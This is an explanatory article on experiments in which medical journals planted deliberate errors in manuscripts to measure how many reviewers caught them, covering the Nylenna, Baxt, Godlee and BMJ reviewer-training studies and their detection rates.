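# How often peer reviewers catch errors deliberately planted in manuscripts

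## Why experimenters plant errors in manuscripts

In peer review, outside experts assess a manuscript before a journal decides whether to publish it. Most scientific journals rely on it, and readers commonly take it as a sign that someone competent has checked the work. Since the 1970s, a small number of researchers and editors have tested how far that trust is deserved. They deliberately put errors into a manuscript, send it to reviewers and count how many the reviewers mention. In the best-known experiments, at the BMJ (a general medical journal) and the Annals of Emergency Medicine (a specialist journal), the average reviewer mentioned between a quarter and a third of the serious errors.

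Researchers now give AI language models the same kind of test, and *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* describes several attempts. Writers on AI reviewing cite the journal experiments for a human baseline to compare with the models' results.

### From submission to decision

An editor reads a new manuscript first and may reject it without sending it to reviewers. When the BMJ described its procedure in the 1990s, two medical editors were rejecting about half of the original articles this way, usually because the articles offered too little that was new, had serious scientific flaws, or lacked a message for general medical readers. Richard Smith, who had by then edited the BMJ for 13 years, put the share rejected without outside review at 60% in *Peer review* (Smith, 2006).

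Manuscripts that pass the initial screening go to outside reviewers, whom the BMJ of the 1990s picked from a database of about 2500 experts. Fletcher and Fletcher (2011) report in *The effectiveness of journal peer review* that biomedical journals normally use one to three reviewers per manuscript. Most use two, to get more than one opinion without taking up too much of the reviewers' time, which journals do not pay for. Under the publisher's current rules, in BMJ's *The peer review process*, most articles need at least two reviews, and each reviewer has two weeks. Editors may have to invite several people before two agree.

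Each reviewer writes a report with comments for the authors, often comments for the editor alone, and usually a recommendation: publish, ask for minor or major revision, or reject. The instructions tend to be brief. In instructions quoted by Fletcher and Fletcher, the New England Journal of Medicine asked for little more than the reviewer's questions and comments and some thoughts on how to improve the manuscript. Checklists exist, but few journals use them. Editors also want more than error-finding. Goldbeck-Wood (1999), in *Evidence on peer review*, mentions originality, relevance and fit with the journal alongside scientific reliability. So a reviewer who explains at length why the question is uninteresting has done part of the job, and the usual instructions do not require a complete list of faults.

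The editor then decides. At the BMJ, a weekly meeting known as the "hanging committee" discussed the papers that still looked suitable after review. Under ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, the guidance of an international committee of medical journal editors, a journal need not send a manuscript out for review, and need not follow the reviewers' advice if it does. Fletcher and Fletcher think reviewers' recommendations should not be binding, partly for statistical reasons. If reviewers judged by tossing a coin, five of them would all agree one time in sixteen. It takes six reviewers to make unanimity rarer than one in twenty, the conventional threshold for ruling out chance, and no journal routinely asks six people.

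### The missing list

Measuring what share of a manuscript's errors a reviewer catches requires knowing how many errors it contains. Nobody knows this for an ordinary manuscript. Honest authors would have corrected the mistakes they knew about, and the reviewers' reports cannot serve as a complete list of errors because they are what the experiment is testing.

Natural errors are mistakes that researchers make in their own manuscripts, and some are found after publication. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles included in 40 systematic reviews (studies that gather all the research on one question) and found published corrections for 24 of the articles, or 19%. The corrections covered 38 errors, six of which were serious enough to bear on a study's conclusions. These figures show that natural errors get past reviewers and editors,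 but they give only a minimum, because a correction appears only when someone notices the mistake and the journal agrees to print it.

Reviewers cannot see some other errors. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on statistical mistakes in published research, points out that reviewers seldom receive the data or code behind an analysis, and they would hardly have time to check them. For some claims, nobody knows the truth yet. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a survey of randomised experiments on peer review, stresses that even the correctness of a finding often becomes clear only through later replication and criticism.

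Comparing reviewers with one another does not reliably show which errors they missed. If one reviewer objects to the statistics and another does not, either the second missed an error or the first raised a false alarm. Experimenters cannot tell which without an independent list of the manuscript's errors.

One alternative is to have editors grade the reviews. Researchers at the BMJ used a questionnaire called the review quality instrument, on which editors score a review from 1 to 5 for such things as its discussion of the study's methods and how constructive and well supported its comments are. A high score means that editors found the review useful, but the reviewer may still have missed errors in the paper. In a study at the Annals of Emergency Medicine that Fletcher and Fletcher cite, editors' ratings of their reviewers correlated only modestly with the reviewers' success at finding planted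 flaws.

### How planting works

A planted error is a flaw that experimenters put into a manuscript on purpose, so that they know where it is. It may be a false statement, such as a conclusion that the results do not support, or the omission of something a reader needs, such as the rules for deciding which patients could enter a trial.

After listing the planted errors, the experimenters send the same manuscript to many reviewers, often hundreds, where an ordinary manuscript would get two. They then check each report against the list and mark every planted error the reviewer mentions. This takes some judgement, since reviewers phrase things differently and may only hint at a problem. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, had two researchers score every report separately, without knowing who had written it, and averaged the two counts. The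 two researchers agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The result is the detection rate, which is the number of planted errors a review mentions divided by the number present, averaged over reviewers. A reviewer who mentions 2 of 8 planted errors has detected 25%. In machine learning, this is called recall. A reviewer who notices an error but doesn't write it down gets no credit for it, so Boudreau treats the published figures as perhaps a lower bound on what reviewers notice.

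Most experimenters also sort their planted errors into two grades. A major error undermines the study's validity or its conclusions, and a minor error does not. The experimenters make this judgment themselves, and others could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. The study of errata divided natural errors in a similar way. Reporting a study's length as 158 weeks when it had run for 216 counted as major. Labelling standard errors as standard deviations (two different measures of spread) counted as minor where it affected only a secondary outcome. The figures people quote from planted-error experiments are mostly for major errors.

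### Inventing a study or altering a real one

The experimenters need a manuscript to put the errors in, and they have two ways of getting one.

One way to plant errors is to make up a study. William Baxt and three fellow researchers did this for the Annals of Emergency Medicine in an experiment they published in 1998. They wrote a report of a fictitious trial of the drug propranolol for migraine pain and put 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. In one of them, the supposed investigators flipped a coin at midnight to decide which treatment to give the next day, so every patient arriving on a given day would get the same one. Inventing a study lets experimenters choose the kinds and number of errors, and reviewers can't look up the original because there isn't one.

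Experimenters who write their own manuscript have to invent everything in it, including the data, and make it convincing enough for a specialist to take seriously. Any mistake they make without noticing goes into the paper but not onto the list of planted errors. They may also be tempted to plant too many errors. A manuscript with 23 deliberate errors may not resemble what reviewers usually receive.

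The other way is to insert errors into a real paper. In an experiment also published in 1998, Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn inserted eight errors, with the authors' consent, into an article on cognitive impairment and mortality in older people that the BMJ had accepted and was about to publish. Schroter and colleagues later put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published trials. The data and prose in these papers are otherwise genuine, and the originals had already been through review at a journal, so there is some reason to hope that few serious flaws remain apart from the planted ones.

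The original manuscript may contain errors of its own, since published trials often need correcting. A reviewer who spots one of these has done good work but earns no points for it.

The larger drawback of altering a published paper is that reviewers can find the original. Schroter and colleagues removed the authors' names and changed the titles and all mentions of the study locations, but some reviewers still found the originals through ordinary literature searches. A few of them assumed that a published paper must be sound, which would make them less critical, while others realised that someone had altered the paper and searched harder for errors. The first reaction would lower the detection rate and the second would raise it, by unknown amounts. Schroter and colleagues judged the overall effect too small to invalidate their conclusions. Godlee's team had largely avoided the problem by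 using a paper that was not yet in print. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes an exercise for trainee neurologists in which the organisers chose papers from 2004 to 2007, old enough that the trainees were unlikely to have read them.

Both kinds of test paper can reach reviewers who don't know the subject well. Editors normally choose reviewers who do, but they cannot do that when a single manuscript goes to several hundred people. Boudreau raises this problem about the migraine paper, which the journal sent to 262 people. Schroter and colleagues tried to reduce it by choosing trials about medical records and communication, which concern every branch of medicine.

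### Who ran the experiments, and what they wanted to know

The psychologist Michael Mahoney ran an early forerunner of these experiments in 1977. He sent referees different versions of one paper to study bias, and also recorded which of them noticed an internal contradiction in it. Medical journals took up the subject about a decade later. In *Peer review*, an editorial written just after an international congress on the subject in Prague, Smith (1997) recalled that ten years earlier there had been almost no evidence about how peer review performed. Smith credits the change to his predecessor at the BMJ, Stephen Lock, together with Drummond Rennie, an editor at the American journal JAMA, and the statistician John Bailar. They thought peer review could be studied like anything else, which struck many people as odd at the time. Lock tested his own selections by choosing which of a run of submissions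 he would publish, then letting all of them go through the normal process. He found that the two selections differed little.

Under Smith this became a standing programme. The BMJ employed its own researchers and, where it could, ran an experiment before changing how it reviewed papers. It tested hiding authors' names from reviewers, telling authors who their reviewers were, and training reviewers. According to Smith's essay *Editorial Misconduct, Freedom and Accountability*, which CrossFit has reprinted, the journal based policy changes on this work and had outside editors handle the resulting papers when it published them itself. Telling authors who their reviewers were made reviews neither better nor worse, but the BMJ adopted the practice on the ethical ground that people who make important judgements should be accountable for them.

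Most of these experiments used planted errors to compare how well different groups of reviewers performed. Godlee's team tested whether hiding authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports would improve detection, and Schroter and colleagues tested whether training would. Because every group faces the same errors, it matters fairly little for these comparisons whether the errors are typical of real ones, provided they are neither so obvious that everybody finds them nor so obscure that nobody does. The Annals of Emergency Medicine experiment, whose team included three of the journal's editors, was meant to measure how well the journal's reviewers could find flaws, rather than to compare groups.

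People now quote the average detection rate from all of these experiments, including those at the BMJ, but that rate depends much more on the experimenters' choices than the comparisons between groups of reviewers do. If Godlee's team had planted eight subtler errors, the average detection rate would probably have been lower, while the comparison between signed and unsigned reviews might have come out much the same.

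## Three experiments of the 1990s

In the 1990s, medical editors ran three experiments. In each, many reviewers read the same flawed manuscript. Two of the teams counted the errors reviewers caught, and many of the figures people still quote come from those counts.

### Flawed reports in two languages

Magne Nylenna, Povl Riis and Yngve Karlsson published the earliest of the three experiments, *Multiple blinded reviews of the same two manuscripts*, in JAMA in 1994. They wrote two short reports of fictitious studies, put methodological flaws in both, and sent them to Scandinavian referees, 156 of whom took part. Some referees read a given report in English, while others read it in their own language.

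Referees tended to rate a report more highly when they read it in English, though the study and its flaws were the same. One possible reason is that the most prestigious medical journals publish in English, so an English manuscript may look like the work of a more ambitious group. Another is that reading in a second language takes effort, which may leave referees less attention for the methods. The ratings cannot separate these explanations.

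Because the referees judged overall quality, the experiment has no detection rate to compare with the later ones. A low rating suggests that a referee saw something wrong but doesn't show what it was. The result is still a reason for caution about the other two experiments, each of which used one version of one paper. If a manuscript's language can change how harshly people judge it, other features of the chosen paper may do so too.

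Nylenna's team also wanted to know what kind of person makes a good referee. Researchers at the BMJ studied that question using real submissions, and their early results appear in Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* (1997), the programme of the Prague meeting. Susan van Rooyen and her colleagues had editors and authors grade 286 pairs of reviews. Scores fell with the reviewer's age, by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average) between 30 and 50, and then levelled off. Reviewers with training in epidemiology or statistics scored a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the rest, and North American reviewers 0.4 higher. Academic rank and the number of papers refereed in a year made no detectable difference, and members of editorial boards tended to do slightly worse. Although the grades were for whole reviews and didn't count errors caught, they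 give an editor little reason to expect a better review from a more senior person.

### A migraine trial that never happened

William Baxt's team at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* carried out its experiment in 1994 and published it in 1998 as *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*. Two months before sending out the test manuscript, the journal wrote to all its reviewers that it would soon evaluate their performance and that they could opt out. The letter did not say how or exactly when the evaluation would happen. According to Boudreau, the journal had 309 reviewers and sent the manuscript to the 262 who were available. Of these, 203 (78%) returned a review.

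The warning may have raised the detection rate, since reviewers who knew a test was coming may have taken more care than usual, and those who doubted their own ability could drop out. The effect was probably small, because the letter was vague and the reviewers had two months to forget it.

The manuscript described a double-blind, placebo-controlled trial, in which some patients receive the drug and others an inert substitute, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who received which. It claimed that propranolol, injected into a vein, relieved the pain of an acute migraine. Baxt and his colleagues wanted the paper to look sound but contain errors that a careful reader should find. The reviewers did not see any authors' names.

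Some of the errors were fundamental flaws in the trial's design. For example, a coin flip at midnight decided the treatment for all of the next day's patients. In a proper randomised trial, chance decides separately for each patient. Allocating by the day causes at least two problems. If staff guess from the first patient's reaction which treatment is in use, they can guess it for everyone else that day, and may then choose whom to enrol accordingly. Patients who arrive on the same day are also no longer independent pieces of evidence, so an analysis that treats them as independent makes the result look more certain than it is.

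The manuscript also gave no criteria for including patients, so a reader could not tell whether the people in the trial had migraine at all, or how they compared with patients elsewhere. The investigators measured pain on an unvalidated scale, meaning that nobody had checked whether its scores track how much pain people feel. The statistical results did not support the conclusions. Other faults were easier to see and required no knowledge of trials: duplicated tables, missing figures, misspelled drug names, outdated references, and a few citations to papers that did not exist.

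On average, the reviewers mentioned roughly three of the ten major errors (32%) and three of the thirteen minor ones (25%). The small difference is surprising, because one might expect experts to focus on serious flaws and pass over spelling.

Baxt's team also reported that 68% of the reviewers did not point out that the results failed to support the conclusions. (The share of major errors missed was also 68%, but that is a separate measure.) This is perhaps the experiment's most telling result, because reviewers could have found the problem just by comparing two parts of the paper, whereas some other errors required specialist knowledge, such as which pain scales are valid.

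Of the 203 reviewers, 117 recommended rejection, 67 revision and 15 acceptance, while four made no recommendation. Those who recommended rejection had mentioned 39% of the major errors and 25% of the minor ones, compared with 30% and 22% for those who recommended revision, and 17% and 12% for those who recommended acceptance. Averaged over the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation, these figures come to about 34% and 23%, slightly different from the overall 32% and 25%. The other four reviewers are too few to account for the difference, so the team may have calculated its averages in more than one way, but the difference is too small to affect the conclusions.

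Reviewers who reported more errors were also harsher, as one would hope, but this does not prove that finding the errors led to the harsher verdict. Careful people may both find more faults and set a higher standard, and a reviewer who has already decided to reject a paper has a reason to list more of its faults. Even the reviewers who rightly advised rejection missed about six in ten of the major errors.

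The 67 reviewers who asked for a revision, a third of those who made a recommendation, are in some ways more troubling than the 15 who would have accepted the paper. They thought the authors could fix the manuscript, but rewriting a report cannot correct how patients were allocated once the trial is over. These recommendations don't show what an editor would have decided after reading two or three of the reviews.

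### Skill or luck

A reviewer's score on one manuscript could be largely luck, since someone who happens to know about migraine or has a free afternoon will find more errors. Callaham, a senior editor at the journal and a member of Baxt's team, could test this because the journal's editors routinely graded each review from 1 to 5. Over three and a half years they graded 4161 reviews by 395 reviewers who had each handled at least three manuscripts. Of these reviewers, 124 had also reviewed the migraine paper.

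The correlation between the average grade editors gave a reviewer and the number of flaws that reviewer reported in the migraine paper was 0.53, so the grades accounted for about 28% of the variation in flaws reported. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

That is a fairly strong relation, given that the grades were subjective and the test used only one paper. It suggests that the number of planted errors a reviewer catches reflects a lasting trait that also shows in reviews of ordinary manuscripts. But most of the variation remains unexplained, so an editor could not rely on the grades to predict how a particular reviewer would do on a particular paper.

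Callaham also tried two measures that are easier to collect: how often a reviewer recommended acceptance, and how often the recommendation matched the editor's final decision. Neither predicted well how many flaws a reviewer reported. Editors who value the reviewers they usually agree with are therefore not necessarily choosing the ones who find errors.

The main weakness of the migraine experiment is that every reviewer received the same manuscript with the same 23 errors. Boudreau suggests that the journal could have varied the number of errors, or given different reviewers different sets of them, to see how the share of rejections changed. A copy without the planted errors would have been especially useful, because without one nobody can tell how many of the 117 reviewers advised rejection because of those errors and how many would have rejected a small trial of an old drug anyway. Nor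 can anyone tell how often reviewers criticized things that were not wrong.

### Eight errors in a BMJ paper

Godlee, Gale and Martyn did include a comparison in their experiment, which JAMA published in the same year. They added eight errors of method, analysis and interpretation to the BMJ article on cognitive impairment, including inconsistent statistical results and findings that the text misinterpreted. Their main measure was how many of the eight errors a reviewer commented on.

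They sent the paper to 420 people from the journal's database and received 221 reports (53%). According to Boudreau, they assigned more people to the groups that had to sign their reports because they expected more refusals there.

The experiment tested two reforms that many people were then recommending. The first was blinding, or removing the authors' names and affiliations from the manuscript. A reviewer who doesn't know that a paper comes from a famous department cannot go easy on it for that reason, and may read it more closely. The second was having reviewers sign their reports. Reviewers who have to sign may take more care, but they may also hold back criticism for fear of making an enemy.

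Godlee's team combined the two reforms in every possible way, which gave four groups, and then added a fifth. Reviewers in the fifth group received the paper in the journal's usual manner, with the authors' names showing and a request to comment anonymously. Unlike the other reviewers, they did not know they were part of a study. People who know that researchers are watching them often try harder, so their detection rate might be a poor guide to everyday reviewing. The fourth and fifth groups differed only in whether the reviewers knew about the study, so comparing them would show whether that knowledge mattered.

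| Group | Authors' names | Report | Knew of the study | Average errors mentioned, of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed | Signed | Yes | 1.7 |
| 2 | Removed | Unsigned | Yes | 2.1 |
| 3 | Shown | Signed | Yes | 1.8 |
| 4 | Shown | Unsigned | Yes | 1.9 (groups 4 and 5 together) |
| 5 | Shown | Unsigned | No | 1.9 (groups 4 and 5 together) |

Reviewers caught an average of about 2 of the 8 errors per report, or 25%. The group averages ranged from 21% to 26%, and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. Godlee and her co-authors concluded that neither blinding nor signing affected how well reviewers detected errors, and that such measures were unlikely to improve their reports.

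"Any effect" is a little strong. Boudreau points out that each group contained only a few dozen reviewers and that the team published little about how much individual counts varied, so the trial could have missed a modest effect. Suppose that individual counts had a standard deviation of 1.2 errors, which would fit the range the team observed, and that the trial compared two equal halves of the 221 reports. By a rough calculation, it would then have had about an 80% chance of finding a difference of 0.45 errors statistically significant, but only about a 25% chance for a difference of 0.2. Blinding almost certainly did not raise the average number of errors caught from two to three. It might have added a fifth of an error, though that would be too small a gain to justify reorganising a journal.

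Other trials from the same years make the null result easier to believe. According to the Peer Review Congress, van Rooyen and her colleagues presented early results from 487 real BMJ submissions at the Prague congress. Neither hiding the authors' names nor telling reviewers each other's names made a significant difference to the quality of the reviews as editors judged it. Amy Justice and her colleagues ran a similar trial of blinding at five American journals. On a five-point scale, the average difference between blinded and unblinded reviews was 0.1, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.3 in one direction to 0.4 in the other.

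Justice's team also found that reviewers often worked out who the authors were. The share of reviews in which blinding succeeded ranged from 50% at one journal to 88% at another. When many reviewers recognise the authors, a trial will tend to understate what perfect blinding could do, but the null result still applies to editors, who can only adopt imperfect blinding. The team also found no difference when it looked only at the manuscripts where blinding had worked.

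The comparison between the fourth and fifth groups matters more for interpreting the detection rate than the comparisons of blinding or signing. If reviewers had done much worse when they did not know about the study, the 25% would overstate what a journal normally gets. The team found no significant difference between any of the groups. However, the abstract of the JAMA paper gives only a combined average for the fourth and fifth groups, and the comparison rests on small numbers. The result offers some reassurance that reviewers did not do unusually well because they knew about the study, but it does not measure the effect precisely.

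Reviewers who could not see the authors' names were less likely to recommend rejection, with an odds ratio of 0.5. For example, if half of the reviewers who saw the names had recommended rejection, only a third of the others would have done so. The confidence interval ran from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1 means no difference, so this could easily be due to chance, and the trial was not designed to test it. If the effect was real, seeing the names made reviewers harsher on this paper without helping them find more of its errors.

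### How individual reviewers did

Reviewers in the BMJ experiment mentioned between zero and five errors, with a median of two. Martyn later described the results in an imaginary dialogue between a journal editor and Socrates. The editor says that a few reviewers commented on four or five errors, more managed one or two, and "quite a lot didn't detect any".

These counts alone do not show that the journal had a handful of excellent reviewers and a larger number of careless ones. If 221 equally able reviewers each had a one-in-four chance of mentioning each of the eight errors, about 22 would mention none, about 24 would mention four or five, and only about one would mention six or more. That is close to what Martyn describes. Eight errors are too few to tell good reviewers from bad ones, even if they are enough to estimate an average over 221 people. Callaham's correlation is better evidence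 that reviewers differ in skill, because it compares their scores on the test paper with their reviews of other manuscripts.

According to the dialogue, a few reviewers felt tricked and wrote angry letters when the team told them what it had done. Their annoyance is understandable, because hardly anyone is trained to review, as the editor admits to Socrates, and the job takes at least a couple of hours and requires a grasp of study design, data analysis and the subject. Socrates replies that the editor has given untrained people a difficult task and then shown that they are not very good at it.

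Almost half of the people the BMJ sent the paper to did not return a report, compared with about a fifth at the Annals. Nobody knows how many errors they would have caught. People too busy to reply might also have been too busy to read closely, in which case the published rate is higher than it would have been for everyone in the database. But journals only receive reports from people who agree to write them, so the rate among those who replied is arguably the one that matters to an editor.

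The two detection rates are closer than they first appear. Godlee's team did not report separate rates for major and minor errors, so the fairest comparison uses all 23 of Baxt's errors. The average reviewer of the migraine paper mentioned about 6.5 of them, or 28%, against 25% at the BMJ. The agreement is striking because Baxt's team used an invented trial at an American specialist journal, while Godlee's used a real paper at a British general journal. But some of it must be coincidence, since each team decided for itself how hard its errors would be to find.

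| Experiment | Test paper | Errors planted | Reviewers who replied | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nylenna, Riis and Karlsson (1994) | Two invented reports, in English and Scandinavian versions | Flaws of method in both reports | 156 | None, because referees rated overall quality |
| Baxt and colleagues (1998) | Invented trial of propranolol for migraine | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 of 262 | 32% of major errors, 25% of minor errors |
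| Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) | Article already accepted by the BMJ | 8 | 221 of 420 | About 25% |

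## The BMJ trial of reviewer training

Hiding authors' names and asking reviewers to sign their reports had done little for error detection at the BMJ, and few of its reviewers had ever been taught how to review. The journal then tested training in the largest of the planted-error experiments, in which about 600 reviewers agreed to review three flawed manuscripts each. Schroter and colleagues (2004) reported the effect of the training. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) analysed the same reviews to see which errors reviewers had caught and missed.

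### Design

The team wanted to know whether trained reviewers would write better reviews than untrained ones, whether a workshop would help more than materials used at home, and whether any benefit would last at least six months. It tested only short training because it judged anything longer unrealistic for a journal to provide or for reviewers to attend.

Nick Black, a professor of health services research, made the test papers from three published randomised trials of different ways to organise clinical work. Each test paper contained nine major and five minor errors.

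The team then randomly assigned the reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training. The assignment method kept the groups similar in age, current research activity, training in epidemiology and statistics, and membership of editorial boards. Earlier work at the BMJ had linked most of these traits to review quality, so an imbalance in them could have been mistaken for an effect of training.

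Everyone reviewed Paper 1 before the training, which gave each reviewer a baseline score. One group then attended a full-day workshop, another received the self-taught package by post, and the control group received nothing. Paper 2 followed two to three months after the training, and Paper 3 about six months after that. The team sent each paper only to people who had returned a review of the previous one.

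The workshop covered what BMJ editors want from a review and how to critically appraise a randomised controlled trial. Participants also took home written instructions and a CD-ROM. The self-taught package used the same materials and contained five exercises. All three test papers described randomised trials, the kind of study the reviewers had practised on, so the training had a better chance of showing an effect than it would have had across a journal's usual mix of submissions.

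The reviewers received the BMJ's standard guidance and had three weeks for each paper. The journal did not pay them, and they knew the papers were part of a study. Schroter and colleagues point out that people may make less effort on an artificial task, or more effort because someone is watching. In Godlee's experiment, reviewers who did not know about the study caught about as many errors as those who did, although the comparison was imprecise. Any such effect should have been the same in all three groups, so it matters less for comparing them than for estimating the average detection rate.

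### Scoring the reviews

Two editors graded every review with the review quality instrument, and the team averaged their scores. The two researchers who counted the major errors did not know which group each reviewer was in.

The team measured agreement between the two raters with the intraclass correlation. This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the reviews, rather than from raters disagreeing about the same review. It was 0.91 for the error counts, so about 9% of the variation came from disagreement between raters, and 0.65 for the editors' grades.

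A single rater's count was typically off by about half an error. This is a rough calculation from the standard deviation of 1.9 errors for Paper 1, which *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on predatory publishing, quotes from the trial. Averaging two raters' counts reduces the noise. Editors evidently agree less on how good a review is than researchers do on whether it mentions a particular flaw, which is a point in favour of planting errors.

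### Who took part

The team assessed 1256 reviewers, and 609 eligible ones (48%) agreed to take part, though the 2008 paper gives the number as 607. Many then dropped out. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each test paper. Only those who had returned one paper received the next, so the 522 must have reviewed Paper 1 and the 418 Paper 3. Those 418 were a third of the people originally assessed.

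Reviewers who dropped out after Paper 1 had caught fewer of its nine major errors than those who went on to review at least one more paper, averaging 2.11 (23%) against 2.67 (30%). The dropouts had also recommended rejection less often (58% against 70%). Editors had graded their reviews slightly lower, at 2.60 against 2.73, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

So the reviewers who stayed in the trial were somewhat better at finding errors. If the half who never joined were also worse at it, the published rates are higher than the rate for the BMJ's reviewers as a whole. This is a guess, because no one tested them. But agreeing to a training experiment with three unpaid reviews is a larger commitment than accepting an ordinary invitation, and those who declined probably included many who review for the journal regularly.

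### How many errors they caught

On average, reviewers mentioned 2.58 of the nine major errors in Paper 1 (29%), 2.71 in Paper 2 (30%) and 3.0 in Paper 3 (33%). Chance variation between reviewers adds little uncertainty to these averages. With 522 reviewers and a standard deviation of 1.9, the 95% confidence interval for Paper 1 is about 2.4 to 2.7 errors.

By Paper 2, many of the weaker reviewers had left and most of the rest had received training. The three averages therefore do not all measure ordinary reviewers, and they are not evidence that reviewers improved with practice. The results look different when the groups are separated.

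| Group | Paper 1, before training | Paper 2, two to three months after training | Paper 3, about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | 2.58 (29%) | 2.71 (30%) | 3.0 (33%) |
| No training | Similar in all groups | 2.13 (24%) | 2.71 (30%) |
| Workshop | Similar in all groups | 2.96 (33%) | 3.18 (35%) |
| Self-taught package | Similar in all groups | 3.14 (35%) | 3.37 (37%) |

The detection rates for reviewers without training were 29%, 24% and 30%. These are the relevant figures for how ordinary BMJ reviewers perform, and they are slightly lower than the ones people usually quote.

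The drop to 24% probably occurred because Paper 2 was harder, since the control group had done about as well as the others on Paper 1 and its members did better again on Paper 3. They may also have taken less trouble over Paper 2. Either way, largely the same people scored six percentage points apart on two papers prepared by the same person with the same number of planted errors. A gap of that size between two experiments with different journals and different errors is therefore very weak evidence of which journal has the better reviewers.

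The trial also provides better evidence than Godlee's that reviewers differ. In her experiment, the spread of individual scores was close to what chance alone would produce, but in this trial it was wider. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of catching each of the nine errors, the standard deviation of the counts would have been about 1.4, but it was 1.9. Some reviewers were consistently catching more errors than others within a single paper. Skill is the most obvious explanation, but the same pattern would appear if some reviewers made more effort, or if some stopped once they had found enough errors to reject the paper.

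All three groups spent less time on Paper 3 than on the earlier papers but caught no fewer errors in it. Familiarity with the task may have made up for the shorter time, or Paper 3 may have been easier.

### Which errors they caught

In all three papers, reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. Randomisation is biased when something other than chance influences which patients receive which treatment. The groups may then differ from the start, so a difference in their results may not be due to the treatment. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection identified this error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers, who also found fewer errors overall.

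It is not surprising that this error came first. Random assignment defines the kind of trial the reviewers were reading, and investigators usually describe how they did it in one place in the methods section, where anyone who knows to look will find it.

The biased randomisation was much easier to catch than the other eight errors, so the average detection rate overstates how well reviewers did on those eight. About two thirds of the reviewers of Paper 1 recommended rejection. Suppose that 65% of them caught the biased randomisation and 35% of the other reviewers did. Then about 55% of all reviewers caught it, and the average detection rate for the other eight errors was about 25%, compared with 29% for all nine. The 65% and 35% are assumptions, but any values consistent with the published results lead to a similar conclusion.

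More than 60% of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection failed to mention a flaw that undermines the whole trial and that no revision can repair. Any who did mention it evidently did not think it serious enough to reject the paper. A detection rate measures whether reviewers notice a flaw, but not whether they judge its seriousness correctly.

Reviewers less often caught errors about the context of the study, which broadly means why the study was worth doing and how it fits with what people already knew. Schroter and colleagues warn editors not to assume that reviewers will detect most major errors, especially errors of this kind.

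The choice of test papers may explain part of this result. Most reviewers could follow trials about medical records and communication, but few would have known the earlier research on such subjects. A reviewer can find a fault in the randomisation by reading the manuscript carefully, but has to know the literature or look it up to find that the authors have misjudged the need for their study. Reviewers an editor had chosen for their knowledge of the subject might have done better on context, but perhaps not on methods.

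Alternatively, reviewers may regard context as less important than methods, or as the editor's responsibility, and so write less about it. In that case, specialists would miss these errors too. The trial did not include a group of specialists, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

### What training changed

On Paper 2, reviewers who had used the self-taught package mentioned an average of 3.14 major errors, those who had attended the workshop 2.96, and the control group 2.13. The differences from the control group were 1.00 error for the package (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.37) and 0.83 for the workshop (0.47 to 1.19). Both differences remained after adjusting for the number of errors each reviewer had caught in Paper 1. Including minor errors did not change the results.

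Schroter and colleagues call the effect of training slight, partly because of the editors' grades, which averaged 2.85 for the self-taught group, 2.72 for the workshop group and 2.56 for the control group. The largest difference was 0.29, and the team had decided before the trial that a difference of less than 0.4 points would not matter to an editor.

"Slight" seems a little harsh for the effect on error detection. One extra error is an improvement of nearly half on the control group's 2.13, or about half a standard deviation, which is respectable for a day's teaching or a training package sent by post. The trained reviewers' performance is still discouraging, though. They missed about two thirds of the major errors in a randomised trial, even though they had just practised appraising such trials and knew that researchers would examine their reports.

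Of the 141 workshop participants who answered the question, 114 (81%) expected their reviews to improve, as did 98 of the 120 people (82%) who had received the package and returned Paper 2.

### Did the effect last?

The trained reviewers still mentioned more errors than the control group on Paper 3, although according to the abstract of the 2004 paper the benefit of training was "no longer apparent". The self-taught group mentioned 3.37 errors, the workshop group 3.18 and the control group 2.71. The advantages had shrunk to 0.66 and 0.47 of an error, and they were no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for baseline scores and the number of comparisons.

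A result that fails a significance test is weak evidence that the effect is zero, especially when the estimate is still more than half its original size. *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a 2023 Cochrane systematic review, reanalysed the same trial by comparing the two trained groups combined with the control group, without the original team's adjustments. The trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 of nine errors and the control group found 2.7, a difference of 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.90). These averages match Paper 3 and not Paper 2, so in this analysis the difference on Paper 3 was clearly above zero.

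Combining the groups gives a more precise estimate, but the original team was right to be careful about baseline differences after so many people had dropped out. Some of the benefit probably lasted, at about half an extra error caught out of nine.

The evidence that the effect faded is stronger for review quality. On Paper 3, the groups' grades did not differ significantly, and the confidence intervals excluded any advantage larger than 0.29 points. This was partly because the control group had improved. Its members who reviewed Paper 3 raised their grades by 0.17 points without any training, perhaps because writing two earlier reviews gave them practice.

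### Stricter verdicts

Training had its most lasting effect on reviewers' recommendations to the editor. All three groups had recommended rejecting Paper 1 about equally often. For Paper 2, 92% of the self-taught group and 84% of the workshop group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. For Paper 3, 91% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the control group.

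The team considered rejection the right answer for all three papers, so these results count as an improvement. The training may have taught reviewers to recognise when a flaw is fatal, or it may have made them stricter in general, for example by telling them how selective the BMJ is. Stricter reviewers would also reject more sound trials. The experiment could have distinguished between these explanations by including a copy of one of the papers without the planted errors, but it did not.

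### Could the dropouts explain it?

In *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a review of randomised trials, Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) rated the BMJ trial as having a high risk of bias from missing participants because the analysis included 418 of the 609 people randomised. When people drop out of a trial, the randomised groups may no longer be comparable.

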